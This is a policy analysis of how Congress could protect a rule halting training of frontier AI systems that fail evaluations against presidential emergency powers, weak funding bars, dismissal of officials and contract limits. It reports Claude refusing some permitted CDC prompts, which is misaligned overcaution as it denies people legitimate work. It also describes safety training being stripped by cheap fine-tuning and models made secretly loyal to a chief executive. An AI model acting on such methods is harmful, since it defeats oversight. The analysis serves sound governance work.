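No Congress can bind a later one. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court repeated that a later Congress may repeal or modify an earlier law expressly or by implication. A clause requiring later laws to name the AI act in order to override it is therefore only a strong hint to judges. The National Emergencies Act and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 both have such clauses, but in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955) the Court accepted that a new immigration law had replaced the 1946 act's rules for deportation hearings without naming it.

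Judges resist finding an implied repeal. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress had kept funding the dam, but the Court held that the funding did not repeal the Endangered Species Act. That helps condition 1, because a president could not treat the project's annual budget as permission to skip evaluations. But fifteen months after the ruling, Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill. It could exempt an AI system the same way, and many members might not notice the provision before voting.

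Legislatures also weaken safety laws without any emergency. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Less than two years later, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, citing delayed technical standards and unexpectedly high compliance costs. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but it also made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI that makes non-consensual intimate images.

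Wording also cannot stop a president from claiming that the Constitution allows him to override the law, but Congress can make that claim less plausible by restricting training more tightly than battlefield decisions. It can also require the president to disclose the claim. A 2002 law requires the attorney general to tell Congress within 30 days when the Justice Department adopts a policy of not enforcing a statute that it considers unconstitutional. A training run could finish in that time, so the AI law would need a deadline of a day or two. A president who believed that secrecy was essential might ignore the disclosure requirement too.

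The strongest clauses are also the most likely to draw a veto, so Congress might have to give up the automatic halt to keep the rest.

### Condition 1 redrafted

Condition 1 is a single sentence in its basic form. A hardened version could read:

1. No federal body, and no company acting for one, may train a frontier system further or deploy it until the system has passed the evaluations in this Act. Further training includes adjusting a copy and building a new system from the old one's weights. Agencies may add evaluations but may not remove or relax them.
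2. This section applies in war and in any emergency. No power under any law, including the emergency and wartime statutes listed in the schedule, permits a departure from it. A later law changes it only by referring to it.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security may permit a defensive use for up to 14 days, on the terms of the narrow waiver. Testing must continue.
4. Further training after a failed evaluation requires a joint resolution that names the system.
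5. No immunity or indemnity covers a breach, and no one may penalise a refusal to take part in one.
6. Anyone who orders a departure from this section, on any legal ground, must tell the inspector and the defence and intelligence committees within 24 hours.
7. Suppliers and project staff may sue, and the activity stops while the court decides.

The schedule would list the DPA, IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and the powers it activates, Public Law 85-804, the Trading with the Enemy Act and the two seizure statutes. Congress would also add matching carve-outs to those laws. The table shows how each power would apply to both versions.

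| Power | Basic condition 1 | Hardened condition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA orders and allocation | The duty survives, but a company with immunity may keep training until a court stops it | The company loses its immunity and can safely refuse |
| Proposed DPA power to revise regulations | Could remove tests that an agency had set | Cannot go below the statutory minimum |
| Declaration of national emergency | No effect by itself | No effect, and the powers it activates cannot override the condition |
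| Public Law 85-804 | Can delete a contract clause that repeats the duty, but not the duty | Can do neither |
| Military construction | Can speed up a data centre, but not excuse training in it | The same |
| IEEPA | Cannot suspend the duty, but can cut off a foreign evaluator | The same, so the required tests need a domestic provider |
| Trading with the Enemy Act and seizure statutes | Can transfer a data centre to officials, who remain bound | The same, with the duty stated expressly |
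| Emergency orders to power plants and reactors | Can supply electricity, but not excuse training | The same |
| Broad waiver in another law, such as the project's founding act | Could cover the condition | Fails unless the other law refers to the condition or clearly overrides it |
| Constitutional claim | Available, and possibly secret | Available, but the president must disclose it within 24 hours |
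| Non-enforcement | Works if nobody with standing learns of the breach | Works if suppliers and staff stay silent |

On a fair reading, the basic condition already survives most of the statutory powers. Hardening it protects against the doubtful readings and, more importantly, changes what people can do in the first few days. If the president cited the DPA and ordered training to continue for 30 days after a failed evaluation, a cloud company's lawyers would have to weigh an uncertain reading of two statutes against a threat of prosecution under the basic version, but they could refuse the same afternoon under the hardened one. If the company continued anyway, an engineer could then halt the run by filing a suit.

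If the president instead kept the order secret and claimed constitutional authority to ignore the disclosure rule, the text would be much less effective. Someone at the company or in the project would still have to refuse, sue or tell Congress before the 30 days were over.

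## Safeguards that do not rest on the statute's wording

A president who ignores condition 1 still needs money, cooperative officials, a supplier and a working model. Congress or a developer could attach a safeguard to any of these, so that an emergency order alone would not remove it.

### Money

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. Most emergency statutes grant authority but no new money, so Congress could back condition 1 with a spending bar:

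> No agency may use funds from this or any other Act to train a frontier system further after it has failed an evaluation.

The Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not made available, would add personal penalties. Violators face discipline, up to dismissal, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. But the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the act.

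The Pentagon broke a similar bar on 31 May 2014, when it sent five Guantánamo prisoners to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier. A spending law barred money for such transfers unless the Pentagon notified congressional committees 30 days ahead, but its letters to them were dated the day of the transfer. The Pentagon argued that the missing notice did not make the transfer unlawful, and that the bar was unconstitutional because notice would have interfered with the president's duty to protect Americans abroad.

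The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, rejected the first argument and declined to rule on the second. It concluded in *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) that the Pentagon had violated the bar and the Antideficiency Act by committing $988,400. By then the prisoners had been in Qatar for almost 12 weeks, which is longer than many AI training runs last.

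Officials can also claim that money for one purpose covers another. During the shutdown of October 2025, the appropriation for military pay had expired, and President Trump paid the troops with leftover research funds. Kogan, who advised the White House budget office under President Biden, calls this plainly illegal in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* (2025). The administration said the research funds had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025).

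That defence would not work if a law expressly prohibited the spending. Under the executive branch's own test, an agency may use an appropriation for an expense it does not mention only if no other law prohibits that expense. The president would have to rely on the Constitution instead. Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* (2025) describes how Trump had already invoked his role as commander in chief in the pay dispute.

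It is unclear who could enforce the bar. Kogan doubts that the Supreme Court would let anyone sue over spending that Congress never approved. GAO can sue when the executive unlawfully withholds money, but not when it unlawfully spends money. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy, quotes a Roll Call report that GAO had not used even that power by September 2026, although the White House was ignoring its findings.

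The wording would have to close several gaps. The 2014 bar covered only funds from one act, so a project could have turned to another agency's budget. The Antideficiency Act lets staff work without an appropriation in emergencies that threaten life or property, and a president might claim that a rival's breakthrough was such an emergency. Private money could also support a project. In the 2025 shutdown the Pentagon accepted a $130 million gift for military pay, though according to Lawfare, spending it on pay would probably have been illegal. A developer could similarly donate computing time.

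A spending bar also does not protect safeguards that need funding. The president can ask Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress decides. GAO considers this illegal, but the Supreme Court let Trump withhold $4 billion this way in September 2025, and he did it again a year later. A president could do the same to the inspector's budget. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the inspector money that never expires and making the project's funds unavailable while the inspector's are withheld.

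### Officials the president cannot dismiss

Condition 2 depends on an inspector who can order a halt without losing the job. For most of the past century, Congress could protect board members by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. Agencies exercise that power when they carry out a law "against private parties", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They do this, for example,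 when they issue binding rules or sue in the government's name.

An inspector who ordered a company's data centre to stop would almost certainly be exercising executive power in this sense. One who could halt only federal bodies would have a slightly better argument for protection from dismissal, because the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. But a single inspector would have been vulnerable even before *Slaughter*. During Trump's first term, the Court let him dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because one person ran the agency (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

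*Slaughter* does not settle every case, but the exceptions offer an AI inspector limited help:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the central bank's board while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service says that the Court upheld the board's protection because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that Cook had not had a chance to answer the case against her. An AI inspector would have no comparable history on either account.
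- **Junior officials.** *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld protection for a prosecutor whom a court had appointed. The Court has since confined that precedent to officials with limited duties and no policymaking role, and *Slaughter* leaves its future open. It is hard to describe a power to stop the government's main AI project as limited.
- **Specialised courts.** The Court left open whether Congress can protect judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, who lack life tenure.
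- **Officials who work for Congress.** Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports. Such an inspector could investigate and inform members, but *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars Congress from giving executive power to an official it can remove, so the inspector could not order a halt.

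Congress could require the project to get an order from an ordinary federal judge, who serves for life, before resuming training. FISA required court orders for surveillance in the same way, but President George W. Bush bypassed the court for more than five years.

A better response to *Slaughter* may be to change what happens when an official is missing. Under condition 2, training continues unless the inspector stops it, so dismissing the inspector removes the obstacle. Congress could instead forbid training until a board certifies that the system has passed. The Congressional Research Service suggests limiting a president's control of an agency through quorum rules and supermajority votes, and notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. If the board needed four of its five members to act and the president dismissed two, it could not certify the system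 and training would have to stop.

The president could still nominate friendlier members, but the Senate would have to confirm them. But an ordinary vacancy could also stop a safe project, which would give officials an excuse to ignore the board. And a missing certificate would not physically prevent anyone from starting a run.

### Contracts

A supplier could negotiate a right to withdraw its model, or to claim damages, if the government removed a safeguard. An emergency order would not necessarily cancel that right.

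The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress largely abolished that treatment in 1989, which left many of the banks short of capital. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its promises, even though Congress had changed the law to deal with a financial crisis.

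In *Winstar*, the government relied partly on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it does not owe damages as a contractor for public and general measures it takes as a government. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the Army lost money when the federal railway authority stopped silk shipments. He recovered nothing because the embargo applied to everyone. The defence failed in *Winstar*, where the leading opinion found that the 1989 law was largely aimed at the government's own contracts.

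A supplier would have a good claim, as in *Winstar*, if an order removed monitoring from its model alone. But an order that suspended monitoring at every AI company would look more like *Horowitz*, and the government might owe nothing. The contract would therefore give the least protection against an order that covered the whole industry.

Even a supplier that won a contract claim against the government would probably get only money. Such claims normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but generally cannot make officials keep a promise. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, was still litigating its damages in 2004, 15 years after the law changed. Its award of about $381 million would be a small expense for an AI project that cost tens of billions.

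A right to withdraw is worth more than a right to damages, but the contract must state it explicitly, because the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a claim is pending. Even then, the government could respond to a withdrawal with a rated order. It could also keep running its copy of the model, since federal law limits a copyright owner to damages when the government uses a work without permission. A supplier willing to drop the safeguard can agree to amend the contract, under Public Law 85-804 if necessary.

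Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, is more optimistic about contracts, arguing that governments cannot unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service. Ten months after it was published, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to change a supplier's terms.

### Refusals and locks in the model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "purely contractual". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If officials had ignored the restrictions, Anthropic might never have known.

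That weakness helped Anthropic answer the charge of sabotage. A supplier that kept a remote switch would have a stronger safeguard but would be easier to label a supply-chain risk, especially under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate".

Refusals trained into a model avoid part of this dilemma because they work without any connection to the developer, but they can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government so that the agency could use Claude.

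Whoever holds a model's weights can usually train away its refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Forethought notes that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research, and that any such process could produce a version without safeguards. A state AI project that held the weights would therefore not need the supplier's help to remove the refusals. Condition 1 would forbid the retraining if the system had failed its evaluation, but that protection depends on the statute's wording.

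*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader kind of refusal, in which the law would require AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders. Human officials hesitate to break the law partly because they fear prosecution or lawsuits, and a would-be dictator needs many of them to cooperate. Replacing officials with AI agents loyal only to their superiors would remove both checks. The paper proposes barring AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law.

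The surveillance programme changed in 2004 only because senior lawyers refused to go along with it. If AI agents did much of an AI project's engineering, including preparing and launching training runs, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. A law-following agent could decline to start a run after a failed evaluation, even if the order to start it was secret.

The agent would still have to decide what the law was. If Congress had enacted a valid waiver and the president had used it properly, the agent should comply. A classified Justice Department opinion that the DPA has displaced condition 1 would be harder to handle. If the agent always accepted such opinions, it would offer no protection against a bad one, but rejecting them would mean overruling the executive's own lawyers. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how AI should interpret a law when the parties disagree. Congress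 could reduce the problem by wording safety conditions clearly and directing agents to treat them as binding until a court rules otherwise.

The project could share custody of the weights by encrypting them and dividing the key among five people, so that any three could rebuild the key but any two would learn nothing about it. This does not require a model to interpret the law. Forethought similarly suggests that access to models without safeguards could require permission from several people. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places, which would reveal tampering but not prevent it.

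The choice of key holders matters more than their number. If the president could dismiss two of the five key holders and compel a third, such as a supplier, to cooperate, the lock would be useless. Judges would be harder to pressure, but they might refuse the role because it is not judicial work. The lock protects only stored weights. The weights have to be decrypted for the system to run, and staff who control the machines may then be able to copy them.

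Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that doing so takes effort and other people's help, and that some leaders would act only if the opportunity was already there. This argument is reasonable for a coup, but a president who wanted to win an AI race would have a strong motive from the start. Technical locks would probably delay such a president, which could give someone time to sue or inform Congress.

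### The objection that developers gain a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and soldiers could die if a model refused a lawful task. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* summarises the Pentagon's position as being that the government is responsible for obeying the law and does not need a vendor to build compliance into its product.

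Amodei answered that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. This argument is weaker if one developer is far ahead, if the model is already part of a weapon, or if the developer decides exceptions case by case. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions.

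Locks required by statute are easier to defend, because if Congress specified the refusals in condition 4, the developer would be carrying out a decision by elected legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly regard aligning AI with law as more legitimate than aligning it with a developer's values. But developers would still choose the training data and settle many unclear cases, so part of the objection remains.

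A more serious risk is that the techniques that teach a model to refuse an illegal order could also make it secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Forethought warns that such loyalty could be very hard to detect. Its proposed remedies include independent audits of the model and its training data, and sharing the full specification of a military model's behaviour with several trusted parties, including legislators from all major parties. The audits would also have to check that the model follows orders permitted by an exception Congress has authorised. Otherwise, a model needed to defend hospitals during an attack might refuse a lawful order under the 14-day waiver.
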